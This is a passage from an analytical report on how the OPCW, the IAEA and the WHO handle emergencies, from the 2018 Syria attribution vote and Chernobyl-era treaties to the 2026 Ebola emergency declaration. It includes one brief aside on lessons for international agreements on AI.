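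The difference between paragraphs 10 and 19 became important when members raised the question of attribution outside Syria. In November 2025 the Director-General, Fernando Arias, replied in the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General to the Conference of the States Parties* (2025) that paragraph 19 states a principle and gives him no authority to create investigation teams for other countries. He said the member states would have to decide on each case, and that a general power had been "out of the question" in June 2018.

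The session also condemned the Salisbury attack. It recorded that OPCW experts had confirmed that a nerve agent was used and that Britain had identified it as a Novichok, but it did not say who was responsible.

### Did the session exceed the Convention?

Speaking for Russia after the vote, Kalamanov (2018) argued in *Statement by Mr G.V. Kalamanov* that none of the OPCW's organs had a mandate to assign blame, and that the parties could create one only by amending the treaty under Article XV. He also argued that assigning blame was a matter for the Security Council, as part of its exclusive power to take coercive measures against states. Syria's ambassador, Al-Sabbagh (2018), gave eight reasons for voting no in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Bassam Al-Sabbagh*, including that a technical organisation should not conduct criminal investigations and that the sponsors had used threats to obtain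 votes.

India's objection carries more weight because India was not defending itself or a close ally. The Embassy of India's *India's two Explanations of Vote in the 23rd session* (2018) describes the Convention as a balance between political bodies that decide and a Secretariat that assists them. India held that the decision upset this balance by giving the Secretariat unprecedented powers. It also complained that the sponsors had bypassed the amendment procedure and pushed through a "divisive vote", even though consensus is the preferred method under the Convention.

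The supporters' main reply is in the decision's preamble, which lists the articles they relied on. Article VIII allows the Conference to take decisions on any matter related to the Convention that a member raises, and requires it to oversee the treaty's implementation and review compliance. Article XII requires it to refer especially grave cases to the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. The preamble also cites a paragraph of the Verification Annex, the treaty's rules for inspections, that requires inspectors investigating an attack to report any information they obtain that might help identify the weapon's origin.

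The Convention's text favours the supporters on compliance. It forbids members to use chemical weapons, and the Conference can hardly review whether Syria obeyed that ban without asking whether Syrian forces carried out the attacks. Article VIII contains no exception for that question.

The argument about the Security Council is weaker still. Naming an attacker is not a coercive measure, and paragraph 10 sends the findings to other bodies to consider. Article XII also assumes that the Conference can recognise a grave case before referring it. Paragraph 10 gives instructions to the Secretariat, which does not fit Kalamanov's complaint that the decision created new obligations for states.

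Russia and India have a stronger argument about the Verification Annex. The relevant paragraph requires inspectors to report evidence of origin that they obtain while investigating an attack, but it does not provide for a permanent team to find the culprit. The sponsors copied the idea of "origin" into paragraph 10 of the decision, but they expanded an incidental duty into a separate job. To justify that, they have to rely on the Conference's general powers.

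India was right that the Secretariat gained influence, since the Executive Council receives the Secretariat's reports but does not approve each investigation in advance. That does not prove the change was unlawful. The complaint about consensus is political, because the Convention expressly allows a two-thirds vote when consensus fails.

If the investigation had required amending the Convention's main articles, Syria could have blocked an inquiry into its own conduct, because a single negative vote at an amendment conference defeats such a change. This explains why both sides cared so much about the procedure, though it does not settle what the treaty permits. On balance, the supporters have the better reading of the treaty in the case of Syria, where the Fact-Finding Mission had already confirmed attacks. They would have found it harder to argue for a general power, but Arias's reading of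 paragraph 19 means they do not have to.

### From a mandate to a penalty

The opponents' next opportunity came in October 2018, when the Executive Council voted on the 2019 programme and budget, which included money for the investigations. It received 27 votes in favour, one short of the 28 it needed, with five against and eight abstentions. In early November a proposal to fund the work partly from a 2016 cash surplus passed by 29 votes to three.

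The Conference took up the dispute at its regular session later that month. Russia and China proposed a working group to review how the OPCW should carry out the June decision, but the proposal was defeated by 82 votes to 30. Russia and Iran proposed amendments to remove the investigators' funding, which were also voted down. The budget then passed by 99 votes to 27. India supported the working group but abstained on the budget because it did not want to harm the organisation as a whole.

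The Secretariat could now staff its Investigation and Identification Team. The team's first report, in April 2020, covered three attacks on the Syrian town of Ltamenah in March 2017. The team found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had used sarin in two of them and had dropped chlorine on a hospital in the third. In a second report, on 12 April 2021, the team blamed Syria for an attack on Saraqib in February 2018.

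On 9 July 2020 the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities and weapons connected with the Ltamenah attacks, disclose any other weapons it still had and correct its earlier declarations. Syria did none of this. On 21 April 2021 the Conference adopted a motion, put forward by France on behalf of 46 countries, that suspended Syria's rights to vote, stand for election to the Executive Council and hold office in the OPCW. Syria remained bound by the treaty and could still attend meetings.

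| Date | Body and question | For | Against | Abstained | Needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 April 2018 | Executive Council: joint inquiry with Russia | 6 | 15 | 17 | 28 | Failed |
| 27 June 2018 | Conference: attribution in Syria | 82 | 24 | 26 | 71 | Passed |
| October 2018 | Executive Council: 2019 budget | 27 | 5 | 8 | 28 | Failed |
| 20 November 2018 | Conference: working group on the June decision | 30 | 82 | 31 | 75 | Failed |
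| 20 November 2018 | Conference: 2019 budget | 99 | 27 | 18 | 84 | Passed |
| 21 April 2021 | Conference: suspension of Syria's rights | 87 | 15 | 34 | 68 | Passed |

The suspension, like the June decision, passed only because abstentions did not count. If they had, it would have needed 91 votes. It still met less opposition than the June decision. *Sanctioning Syria*, an analysis of the vote on the disarmament blog The Trench, shows that eight states, including India, South Africa and Viet Nam, moved from voting no in 2018 to abstaining in 2021. Botswana and the Philippines moved from no to yes, and no state moved from yes to no. It is unclear from the figures whether the team's evidence persuaded these governments or whether they had tired of defending Syria.

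The June 2018 session took place within a month of the request, but the first findings took nearly two more years and the penalty almost three. Even then, Syria's government did not give in. The Trench puts the number of Syrian chemical attacks between 2014 and 2018 at over 300, of which the team had attributed only four by April 2021.

### After the fall of Assad

President Bashar al-Assad's government fell on 8 December 2024. Four days later, the OPCW's Executive Council held an extraordinary meeting at the Director-General's request (OPCW, 2024). Syria's new authorities promised to cooperate, and from March 2025 inspectors visited declared and suspected sites, took samples and interviewed former experts.

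Syria began to use the emergency procedure itself. On 16 July 2025, Qatar requested an Executive Council meeting on Syria's behalf about events that had disrupted the inspectors' work, and the Council met on 22 July. The OPCW's *Expedited On-Site Destruction of Any Remnants of Chemical Weapons* (2025), which the Council adopted that October, mentions air strikes on suspected sites among the obstacles. It also allows Syria and the Secretariat to destroy dangerous finds on site without waiting for the Council to approve each plan.

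The OPCW had to change its procedure to restore Syria's rights. Under the 2021 decision, the suspension would last until the Director-General reported that Syria had completed everything the Executive Council had demanded in 2020. The new government could not do this quickly, partly because the old one had kept its programme secret and left gaps in the records. In November 2025 the Conference therefore authorised the Executive Council to restore the rights after considering "any progress made". The OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025) states that this sets no precedent.

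The Executive Council restored Syria's rights by consensus on 9 July 2026, adopting a decision that Qatar had submitted with 66 co-sponsors. Abdulghany notes in *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* that 19 of the 26 issues the Secretariat had raised about Syria's declarations were still open ten days before the decision. The Council had in effect rewarded cooperation before Syria met the original conditions. This was reasonable, since a government that opens its sites needs some sign that doing so will count in its favour, but it makes the conditions of any future suspension look more negotiable.

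In May 2026 the inspectors and the Syrian government found 42 undeclared aerial bombs, and the OPCW verified their destruction in August. The new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, said in a speech on 24 November that this was the first verified destruction of declared chemical weapons in Syria since 2014, according to Ibrahim (2026), *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*, a report for the Syrian state news agency. The find supports one of the extraordinary session's conclusions of June 2018, that Syria had failed to declare its whole arsenal, but inspectors reached the bombs only after the government had changed. In early November 2026 they identified what they believe to be more equipment for making or using chemical weapons.

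## What did the IAEA's emergency meetings produce after Chernobyl and Fukushima?

The OPCW's emergency meetings on Syria and Salisbury dealt with accusations, but the IAEA has also held emergency meetings after accidents. Five months after the Chernobyl disaster, a special session adopted two treaties by acclamation, an unusually concrete result for such a meeting. The Fukushima accident led to more meetings but no new treaty. Since 2022, governments have met urgently at the IAEA over armed attacks in Ukraine, Iran and the United Arab Emirates, with little visible effect on the fighting.

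### A fast body and a slow one

The Board of Governors has 35 member states and has met within days of a request from one or two of them. On 26 February 2022, two days after Russia invaded Ukraine, Poland and Canada asked for a meeting. It opened on 2 March, according to the Polish government's *The IAEA Board of Governors in Vienna adopted a Resolution* (2022). The agency's Director General can also request a meeting. On 22 June, the IAEA (2025) announced that the Board would meet at ten the next morning at Director General Rafael Grossi's request.

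A special session of the General Conference needs a request from the Board or a majority of members, and can take up to four months to open. After Chernobyl, it opened 151 days after the accident. The delay did little harm because the Conference was meeting to adopt treaties, which had to be drafted first. The session also let countries without nuclear power take part. Colombia's delegate said that states like his had until then been "mere spectators" of such questions.

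### Chernobyl: two treaties in five months

The Soviet Union said nothing publicly about the explosion at Chernobyl for two days, until after instruments in Sweden had detected the fallout. Much of what followed was meant to ensure that the next government to have a nuclear accident would warn its neighbours.

| Date in 1986 | Days after the accident | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 26 April | 0 | A reactor at Chernobyl explodes |
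| 21 May | 25 | The Board decides that experts should draft two agreements |
| 21 July to 15 August | 86 to 111 | Government experts write both texts |
| 25 to 29 August | 121 to 125 | Soviet experts explain the accident at a review meeting |
| 24 to 26 September | 151 to 153 | The special session meets and adopts the treaties |
| 27 October | 184 | The first treaty enters into force |

*Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986), the IAEA Board's report to the session, includes both drafts and a record of the experts' last meeting. Experts from 62 member states and representatives of ten international organisations worked in Vienna for four weeks under a Dutch ambassador and approved both drafts by consensus.

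The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident requires a state that has an accident to notify "forthwith", directly or through the IAEA, any country the accident may affect. The state must then send what it knows about the cause, the radioactive release, the weather and the protective measures it has taken or planned. Every party must name a contact point that others can reach at any hour.

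The second treaty, the Convention on Assistance, settles in advance how countries help each other. A party can ask any other for experts or equipment, and that party must promptly say whether it can provide them. Unless the two agree otherwise, the country that asked for help directs the work on its own territory.

The IAEA's *Record of the Eighth Plenary Meeting* (1987) shows that the session adopted both treaties on its last day and opened them for signature at once. The drafters had made it easy for the treaties to take effect. Each needed the consent of only three states, followed by a 30-day wait, and a signature counted as consent unless the state signed subject to ratification. The notification treaty therefore entered into force a month after the session, and the assistance treaty followed in February 1987.

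Some governments disliked the haste. The Philippine delegate, in the IAEA's *Record of the Sixth Plenary Meeting* (1987), said that a month of drafting had left governments unable to study the texts thoroughly. He also thought that three states were too few to bring a treaty into force in an agency with 113 members. His first point was fair, but the low threshold did little harm, because a treaty binds only the states that join it and a higher threshold would have made willing governments wait for reluctant ones.

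### Why governments agreed so quickly

The experts could work from guidelines the IAEA had already written on reportable accidents and emergency assistance. The Argentine expert complained that the notification draft fell short of them. Turning existing recommendations into obligations takes much less time than working out the technical content from nothing.

Soviet cooperation also helped. At the August review meeting, Soviet experts gave foreign colleagues a detailed account of the accident. The Conference thanked them for it in its closing text, set out in the IAEA's *Draft of a Final Document* (1986). Neither treaty names Chernobyl or blames anyone. The Soviet government, which had just failed to warn its neighbours, could therefore support a duty to warn them next time without admitting fault.

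Countries with nuclear industries also needed to reassure their own citizens, and promising to send a warning was an easy way to win back some trust. Indonesia's delegate said Chernobyl had dealt nuclear energy a near-fatal blow, and Italy's expert doubted that any country should go on developing nuclear power without public support.

The meeting worked by consensus, so any expert could have blocked agreement. Iran had said earlier that it would block the notification text, and Spain had said it would stay out of the treaty if the others rejected its proposals. Both gave way on the last day. The chairman let experts put their objections in the meeting's official record, so they could prove at home that they had raised them.

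### The accidents that governments need not report

The notification treaty applies only when radioactive material has crossed or may cross a border and could be of "radiological safety significance" for another state. The government responsible for the accident makes the first judgement on both points. If it has to evacuate its own towns but expects the fallout to stay within its borders, it need not report anything.

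Austria, Italy and Switzerland proposed that a government should also have to report an accident if it had taken emergency measures to protect its own population. This would have been easier to check, because an evacuation is visible, while the danger to other countries has to be forecast. The Swiss expert pointed out that European governments had interpreted the same international radiation limits very differently after Chernobyl. Opponents replied that the proposal went beyond what the Board had asked for. Italy agreed to sign the treaty, subject to ratification, but said on the last day of the special session that it still found this part unsatisfactory.

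Drafters of an AI agreement would face a similar choice. A government can confirm that a developer has shut down a system much more easily than it can predict whether the system will cause harm abroad.

The other dispute was about nuclear weapons. Argentina, France, Greece, India, Iran, Japan and Spain wanted the treaty to cover every nuclear accident that could endanger another country. The final text covers reactors "wherever located", including military ones, but leaves out weapons and weapons tests. Until the day before the talks ended, the American expert had instructions to oppose any mention of weapons, even an implicit one.

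On the last morning, the experts compromised on a new article under which parties "may notify" other accidents. The American, British and Chinese experts said their governments would do so, and the Soviet expert said the article created the conditions for such notification. India's expert was not satisfied, arguing that if weapons were as safe as their owners claimed, the owners would have virtually nothing to report and no reason to object. He spoke of "congenital defects" in the drafts but did not block them.

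Governments also put off the question of who pays for accident damage. Luxembourg was not ready to sign the assistance treaty but joined the consensus at the session, partly because the Conference agreed to study liability further, including the polluter-pays principle. The Philippines asked for minimum safety standards that countries would commit to. The Conference instead reaffirmed that each country was responsible for the safety of its own nuclear plants.

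### After Fukushima, a declaration instead of a treaty

Japan could not sign the two treaties immediately in September 1986, but its delegate promised that his government would promptly inform the IAEA and affected states of any accident in Japan that might have effects abroad. When an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi plant on 11 March 2011, the rules on notification already existed, and the argument was instead about how safe plants had to be and who should check them.

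The IAEA held a ministerial conference from 20 to 24 June 2011. In September the Board approved an action plan on nuclear safety, which the General Conference endorsed at its regular session. The plan called on countries to reassess their plants against extreme natural hazards and to invite international reviewers, but taking part was voluntary.

The Convention on Nuclear Safety, a separate treaty of 1994, requires its parties to report regularly on the safety of their civil nuclear power plants and to review one another's reports. The parties held an extraordinary meeting from 27 to 31 August 2012, more than 17 months after the Fukushima accident. They set up a working group on making the treaty more effective but did not amend it.

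Switzerland then proposed an amendment that would have required countries to design and build plants to avoid releases that cause long-term contamination off site, and to apply the same objective to existing plants when identifying safety improvements. In 2014 the parties voted to send the proposal to a diplomatic conference, which met in Vienna on 9 February 2015. They could not agree on the amendment there and instead adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety by consensus. The declaration, which is not legally binding, keeps the Swiss objective as a principle for new plants and calls for "reasonably practicable" improvements to old ones.

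Cost probably explains most of the difference from 1986. Sending a warning costs a government very little, while the Swiss amendment could have required expensive work on old reactors. The United States was among those that opposed it. The amendment would also have needed ratification by three quarters of the parties and would have bound only those that ratified it, leaving two sets of rules. Time may also have mattered, since the diplomatic conference met nearly four years after the accident, when much of the pressure on governments had gone.

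### The Board on Ukraine

On 3 March 2022, the second day of the meeting that Poland and Canada had requested, the Board adopted a resolution by 26 votes to two, with Russia and China voting against. The resolution deplored Russia's seizure of nuclear facilities and called on Russia to stop all actions against Ukrainian nuclear sites. The Deccan Herald's *IAEA board deplores Russian invasion of Ukraine, only two votes against* (2022) lists five abstentions, by India, Pakistan, Senegal, South Africa and Vietnam.

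Russian forces took the Zaporizhzhia plant, Ukraine's largest, the next day and have occupied it ever since. In November 2022 the Board adopted its third resolution on Ukraine, by 24 votes to two with seven abstentions. SABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board again urges Russia to end actions* quotes a passage saying that Russia "has not heeded" the Board's calls. Support had shrunk further by the seventh resolution, in March 2026, which passed by 20 votes to four with ten abstentions. The United States voted against for the first time, calling the text unnecessary and unhelpful to peace, according to a Reuters report by Murphy.

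The Board also held an extraordinary meeting on 30 January 2026 about Russian strikes on Ukraine's electricity grid. Nuclear plants need outside power to cool their reactors, and emergency generators can fail. The Netherlands requested the meeting with the support of 11 other countries. The meeting would not produce a binding outcome, so the aim was to increase diplomatic pressure on Russia, according to Insurance Journal's *UN Nuclear Watchdog Discusses Risks to Ukraine's Nuclear Safety After Russian Strikes* (2026).

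The 12 countries asked Grossi for a written assessment of the risks before the Board's regular meeting in March. Russia's ambassador objected that the subject was outside the Board's remit. *IAEA Board Discusses Nuclear Safety in Ukraine* (Davenport, 2026) reports that the attacks continued. A week later, Grossi said that attacks on the grid had caused a reactor to disconnect and shut down automatically. IAEA experts were inspecting substations at the time, but their mission had started before the Board met, so it did not result from the meeting.

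### The Board on Iran and the Gulf

On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, the rules that let inspectors check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use (The Jerusalem Post, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*). Israel began attacking Iranian nuclear sites the next day. Russia requested an urgent session, which the Board's chair convened for 16 June (IAEA, 2025). The United States bombed three sites early on 22 June, and the Board met again the day after.

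At the second meeting, Grossi described craters at the underground enrichment plant at Fordow and said he expected very significant damage. In *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors*, he added that nobody had yet been able to assess the damage below ground. He asked Iran to let inspectors return and account for its uranium, including 400 kg enriched to 60%, which is close to weapons grade. Iran suspended cooperation instead. It has since allowed some visits to undamaged sites, but none to the bombed ones.

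Russia called for another special session when the United States and Israel attacked Iran again in 2026. The Board met on 2 March, two days after the war began. Grossi told it that the IAEA had no indication of damage to any Iranian nuclear site and could not reach Iran's nuclear regulator (IAEA, 2026). Moments later, Iran's ambassador said that one site had been a target (Arab News, *No sign Iran's nuclear sites were hit, IAEA says*, 2026). Without an answer from the regulator, the Board had little chance of settling that day whether the site had been hit.

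| Emergency meeting | Who requested it | Days after the event | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3 March 2022, invasion of Ukraine | Canada and Poland | 6 | Resolution, 26 votes to 2 |
| 16 June 2025, Israeli attacks on Iran | Russia | 3 | Briefing and debate |
| 23 June 2025, American attacks on Iran | The Director General | 1 | Damage report, call for inspectors to return |
| 30 January 2026, strikes on Ukraine's grid | The Netherlands, with 11 others | Continuing attacks | Request for a written risk assessment |
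| 2 March 2026, attacks on Iran | Russia | 2 | Briefing and disputed facts |
| 5 June 2026, drone strike in the UAE | Egypt, Jordan, Morocco and Saudi Arabia | 19 | Briefing and condemnations |

The meeting on 5 June 2026 was closest to a meeting about an accident. On 17 May a drone had set fire to a generator at the Barakah nuclear plant in the United Arab Emirates, without injuring anyone or raising radiation levels. The Emirates let Grossi visit the plant three days before the Board met, and the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE Calls for Strengthened International Protection of Peaceful Nuclear Facilities* (2026) reports that members praised the country's openness. But the Emirates blamed pro-Iranian militants in Iraq for the attack. AFP's *UAE nuclear plant attack "serious compromise of nuclear safety"* (2026) reports that Iran used its statement to complain of 17 waves of American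 and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities.

The Board took its formal steps against Iran separately. At its regular meeting the following week, it voted 21 to three, with ten abstentions, to demand that Iran report its uranium stocks (Internazionale, *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran report uranium stocks*, 2026). On 9 September it voted 23 to three, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the UN Security Council. Russia, China and Niger voted against both times.

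The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) describes Council action as unlikely because Russia and China can veto it. A similar report in 2006 did lead to UN sanctions, which returned in 2025 after a long suspension. After the September vote, Iran said it would accept inspections again only as part of a wider diplomatic agreement.

### Accidents compared with accusations

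After an accident, governments can agree on what everyone should do next time without deciding who was at fault, so even the country where it happened can join a consensus. A meeting about an accusation usually ends in a vote, and the accused state has good reason to argue that the meeting should not discuss the matter at all. Russia argued this about Ukraine's grid. Iran, Russia and China made a similar argument in September 2026, saying that the decision to report Iran lacked a legal basis and risked politicising a technical question.

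In 1986 the Soviet Union sent experts to Vienna to explain the Chernobyl accident, and other governments thanked them. An accused government has less reason to share information, because opening its sites may give others evidence against it. Iran also fears for the security of its facilities. The IAEA can convene its Board overnight, but it still depends on the state concerned for most of what the Board needs to know.

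The two kinds of meeting overlap, though. After Chernobyl, the Soviet Union was accused of keeping quiet while fallout spread across Europe. Governments responded with a general duty to give warning, which was probably the most the Soviet Union would have accepted. Fukushima produced no new treaty, even though there was no hostile state to blame. Governments agree more easily when no one is accused, but that doesn't make them accept expensive obligations.

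The Board's record since 2022 is also a poor guide to accusation meetings in general, because all six of its meetings in the table concerned wars, which an inspection agency can't stop. In peacetime, a session called over accusations can give inspectors new powers, as an OPCW session did in 2018. Even during a war, the Board's meetings gave governments a prompt account of what the agency knew about the damage and a way to request further reports.

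Governments might get more from such meetings by keeping facts separate from blame. Britain tried this in June 2026. In *UK statement to the extraordinary IAEA Board of Governors meeting, June 2026*, Farrey (2026) said her country would speak only about Barakah and leave other issues to the regular meeting the following week, but she finished by condemning Iran's attacks on the Gulf states.

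## How does the WHO decide that an outbreak is an international emergency?

The Director-General of the World Health Organization decides whether an outbreak is an international emergency, and does not need a vote of the member states. In the chemical and nuclear regimes, somebody has to ask for an emergency meeting, and the members then decide what to do. Governments still control much of what the Director-General knows, so the International Health Regulations begin with a duty to report. In a new use of the power, Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared an Ebola outbreak a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) in May 2026 before convening the experts who advise on such decisions.

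### From a local report to Geneva

Annex 2 of the Regulations is a flow chart for national health officials. The current version, in the WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), sorts events into three groups. Governments must report even a single case of smallpox, SARS, polio from wild virus or a new subtype of human influenza. For a second list of diseases, which includes cholera, yellow fever and Ebola, officials first work through four questions. The third group covers anything else that might matter abroad, including diseases that nobody has identified yet, and the same questions apply:

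- Does the event have a serious impact on public health?
- Is it unusual or unexpected?
- Could it well spread to other countries?
- Are other countries likely to restrict travel or trade because of it?

If the answer to any two is yes, the government must notify the WHO. The annex sets no minimum number of cases or deaths. The fourth question is about how other governments might react, which can make a fairly ordinary outbreak notifiable. For example, if trading partners might ban a country's fish, its government would have to report a serious cholera outbreak even if the outbreak was expected and unlikely to cross a border.

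National authorities must be able to assess an urgent report within 48 hours, and they then have 24 hours to notify the WHO. The WHO should therefore hear within three days of the report reaching national authorities, though the deadlines don't cover the time before anyone notices the outbreak.

The WHO can also follow up reports from other sources. When it asks a government to verify one, the government must reply within 24 hours. If the government then refuses help in assessing the event, the WHO should tell other countries what it knows, provided the danger is great enough to justify it.

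The WHO generally keeps a government's notification from other countries until the Director-General declares a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) or the WHO confirms international spread. It can share the notification sooner in some cases, such as when the country can't contain the outbreak. Confidentiality gives a government some reason to report early, while it is still unsure what it is dealing with.

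### Who decides, and on what grounds

A public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) is an extraordinary event that puts other countries at risk through the international spread of disease and may require a coordinated response. The definition has no numerical thresholds, unlike the terms of the World Bank's pandemic bonds. Under Article 12 of the International Health Regulations, the Director-General must consider information from the affected country, the Annex 2 questions, the advice of the Emergency Committee, the scientific evidence, and the risks to health and international traffic.

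If the Director-General and the affected country agree that there is an emergency, the committee advises only on temporary recommendations. If they still disagree after 48 hours, the committee also advises on whether there is an emergency, but the Director-General makes the final decision.

The Director-General selects the committee's members from a roster of experts, and at least one should be an expert the affected country has nominated. The members elect their own chair and can meet by video. The affected country may not delay the meeting in order to present its views.

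Only the Director-General can start the procedure; neither member states nor the committee itself can convene the committee. An affected country may formally propose ending a PHEIC, but the Regulations give no country the right to propose declaring one. This is a serious gap compared with the OPCW, where a third of the members can force a session even if its Director-General and Executive Council would rather wait.

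Between 2009 and 2023, Directors-General convened committees on ten events and declared seven of them PHEICs, according to *Current practice in implementing the IHR provisions*, a presentation by Dolea, a WHO official. The other three were the respiratory disease MERS, yellow fever in 2016 and an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018.

### What binds governments

The Regulations are binding law, but they define temporary recommendations as "non-binding advice". The firm obligations mostly concern information.

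| Step | Time limit | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Government notifies the WHO of a possible PHEIC | 24 hours after assessing it | Binding |
| Government answers a WHO request for verification | 24 hours | Binding |
| Director-General and affected country try to agree | 48 hours | The country cannot block a PHEIC |
| Governments follow temporary recommendations | Advice lapses after three months unless extended | Not binding |
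| Government tells the WHO about border measures that go beyond its advice and seriously disrupt traffic | 48 hours after imposing them | Binding |

Article 43 allows governments to go further than the WHO recommends. They must base their measures on scientific principles and the available evidence, and may not restrict traffic more than reasonable alternatives would. If a government refuses entry to travellers or delays them for more than 24 hours, it must explain its reasons to the WHO. The WHO can ask it to reconsider but cannot force it to. The Regulations contain no penalties, and arbitration is compulsory only for governments that have accepted it.

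Temporary recommendations also may not continue beyond the second World Health Assembly (the annual meeting of all WHO members) after the declaration. But the polio emergency has lasted since May 2014, and Dolea notes that the Assembly endorsed further temporary recommendations for both polio and COVID-19.

A declaration still has practical effects. It obliges the WHO to help countries obtain vaccines, tests and medicines, and allows the WHO to share information it had kept confidential. Other organisations also use it to decide when to start their own work. *Day Zero* (IPPS, 2026), a statement from the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat, took the Ebola declaration as the start of its "100 Days Mission", an effort to have tests, treatments and vaccines ready within 100 days.

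### The 2025 rules and the pandemic emergency

The World Health Assembly adopted a large set of amendments to the Regulations on 1 June 2024, and they took effect on 19 September 2025. Amendments bind every party that does not reject them in time. Eleven states, including Argentina, Israel, Italy and the United States, rejected these, so different versions of the Regulations now apply to different countries. Seven of the eleven said they needed their parliaments' approval first.

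The best-known change is a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency". It is a PHEIC involving a communicable disease that meets four further conditions:

- The disease has spread widely to and within several countries, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It exceeds, or is at high risk of exceeding, what their health systems can handle.
- It causes, or is at high risk of causing, substantial social or economic disruption.
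- It requires rapid, fair and closely coordinated international action that involves the whole of government and society.

Because a high risk is enough to meet the first three conditions, the Director-General can declare a pandemic emergency before hospitals are full. He uses the same procedure as for a PHEIC and must first decide whether the outbreak is a PHEIC.

The new "pandemic emergency" category changes little in the Regulations themselves. Almost every article on emergencies applies to a PHEIC "including a pandemic emergency", and the recommendations are only advice at both levels. The category therefore serves mainly as a stronger warning, although the separate Pandemic Agreement relies on the same determinations and attaches its own duties to them.

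Governments rejected a proposal for an "early action alert" below the level of a PHEIC. The amendments require the Director-General to give all parties a list of the committee's members and the evidence supporting the recommendations.

### Ebola in 2026

On 5 May 2026 the WHO learned of suspected cases in Ituri, a north-eastern province of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. It sent a team, but samples tested in the field were negative (WHO 2026). The WHO later warned that GeneXpert, a rapid testing platform, cannot detect Bundibugyo virus, the species of Ebola virus responsible, which may explain the negative results. The national laboratory in Kinshasa confirmed Ebola on 14 May.

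Uganda then reported two confirmed cases in its capital, Kampala, on 15 and 16 May, in travellers from the Congo who had no apparent link to each other. Early on Sunday 17 May, after consulting both countries' health ministers, Tedros declared a PHEIC but ruled out a pandemic emergency.

The WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) applies the three parts of the definition in turn. It calls the event extraordinary partly because eight of the first 13 samples were positive, which suggested a much larger outbreak than had been detected. Ituri had 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths, and at least four health workers had died. No approved vaccine or treatment existed for the Bundibugyo virus. The Kampala cases showed that the virus had already crossed a border. Countries also needed to coordinate their surveillance and response, which met the last part of the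 definition.

The WHO acted so early that some facts were still unsettled. Its statement first listed a confirmed case in Kinshasa, which the WHO removed the same day after a second test came back negative. The mistake did not affect the justification for declaring a PHEIC, which relied on much stronger evidence from Ituri and Kampala.

Three days later, Tedros told reporters that he was the first Director-General to declare a PHEIC before convening a committee. He said urgent action was needed, citing cases in several towns, infections in health facilities, fighting that had newly displaced over 100,000 people, and heavy movement in and out of a mining area (WHO, 2026).

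It is less clear that the Regulations allow this. Article 12 lists the committee's advice among what the Director-General "shall consider", which could mean that he has to hear it first. But under the same article, when the affected country agrees, he must seek the committee's advice only on recommendations. Tedros's reading seems better, because otherwise there would be little need for a separate procedure when the country disagrees. The committee met on 19 May and agreed with him on both the PHEIC and the pandemic emergency, so there was little reason to dispute his reading.

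Tedros issued the temporary recommendations on 22 May. The WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) gives separate advice for affected countries, their neighbours and everyone else. The Congo and Uganda were to trace contacts and monitor them for 21 days, screen departing travellers, and prevent cases and contacts from travelling abroad except for medical evacuation. Other countries were to prepare for arriving cases. The WHO did not recommend suspending flights or refusing entry to travellers from the two countries.

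The committee met again on 18 August, and new recommendations followed on 24 August. The WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) records that the committee praised Uganda, which had found no new cases since 16 July, and expressed "grave concern" about the Congo. ESCMID's *Day-100 update Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak* (2026), from a European society of infectious disease specialists, counted 5,514 confirmed cases and 2,642 deaths in the Congo by 22 August. This was already the second-largest Ebola outbreak on record by confirmed cases. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response titled its 100-day statement *We Are Losing the Fight Against the Bundibugyo Ebola Outbreak* (2026).

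The committee met for a third time on 17 November, after confirmed cases in the Congo had more than doubled again, to 11,613. The WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reports that 452 of the 720 deaths in the previous three weeks occurred outside treatment centres, so many patients were still not getting care in time. Tedros kept the PHEIC in force and issued new recommendations on 25 November. Xinhua's *WHO updates Ebola response recommendations, urging better security and faster research* (2026) reports that they called for faster trials of vaccines and treatments.

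A fast declaration was not enough to contain the epidemic. It may still have helped, since nobody can know how the outbreak would have gone with a later one. The main obstacles were in the Congo, where the WHO described rising insecurity as the greatest obstacle to expanding the response. A declaration can bring in money and experts, but it can't give them safe access to patients. Uganda had few cases and had stopped transmission by late July.

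### How earlier alarms compare

| Outbreak | First report used here | PHEIC declared | Time between | Committee's advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ebola, West Africa | Guinea's report, March 2014 | 8 August 2014 | Over four months | In favour |
| COVID-19 | China's reply to the WHO, 3 January 2020 | 30 January 2020 | 27 days | Divided, then in favour |
| Mpox | British notification, 7 May 2022 | 23 July 2022 | 77 days | Against, then no consensus |
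| Ebola, Congo and Uganda | Suspected cases, 5 May 2026 | 17 May 2026 | 12 days | In favour, two days afterwards |

The table gives only a rough idea of speed because the starting points differ. In the 2014 Ebola outbreak, the committee did not meet until August, although Guinea had reported the disease in March. This delay came before the experts were involved, and only the Director-General could have ended it. In the Ebola epidemic in Ituri and neighbouring North Kivu a few years later, by contrast, the committee first considered the outbreak in October 2018, according to Dolea's timeline, but the declaration came only in July 2019.

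In January 2020 the committee did meet promptly. On 22 January its members disagreed about whether the new coronavirus was a PHEIC. Tedros reconvened them the next day, after new containment measures in Wuhan, and invited Japan, South Korea and Thailand to describe their cases. The committee advised against declaring a PHEIC but was ready to reconsider. A week later it advised declaring one. Tedros accepted its advice both times.

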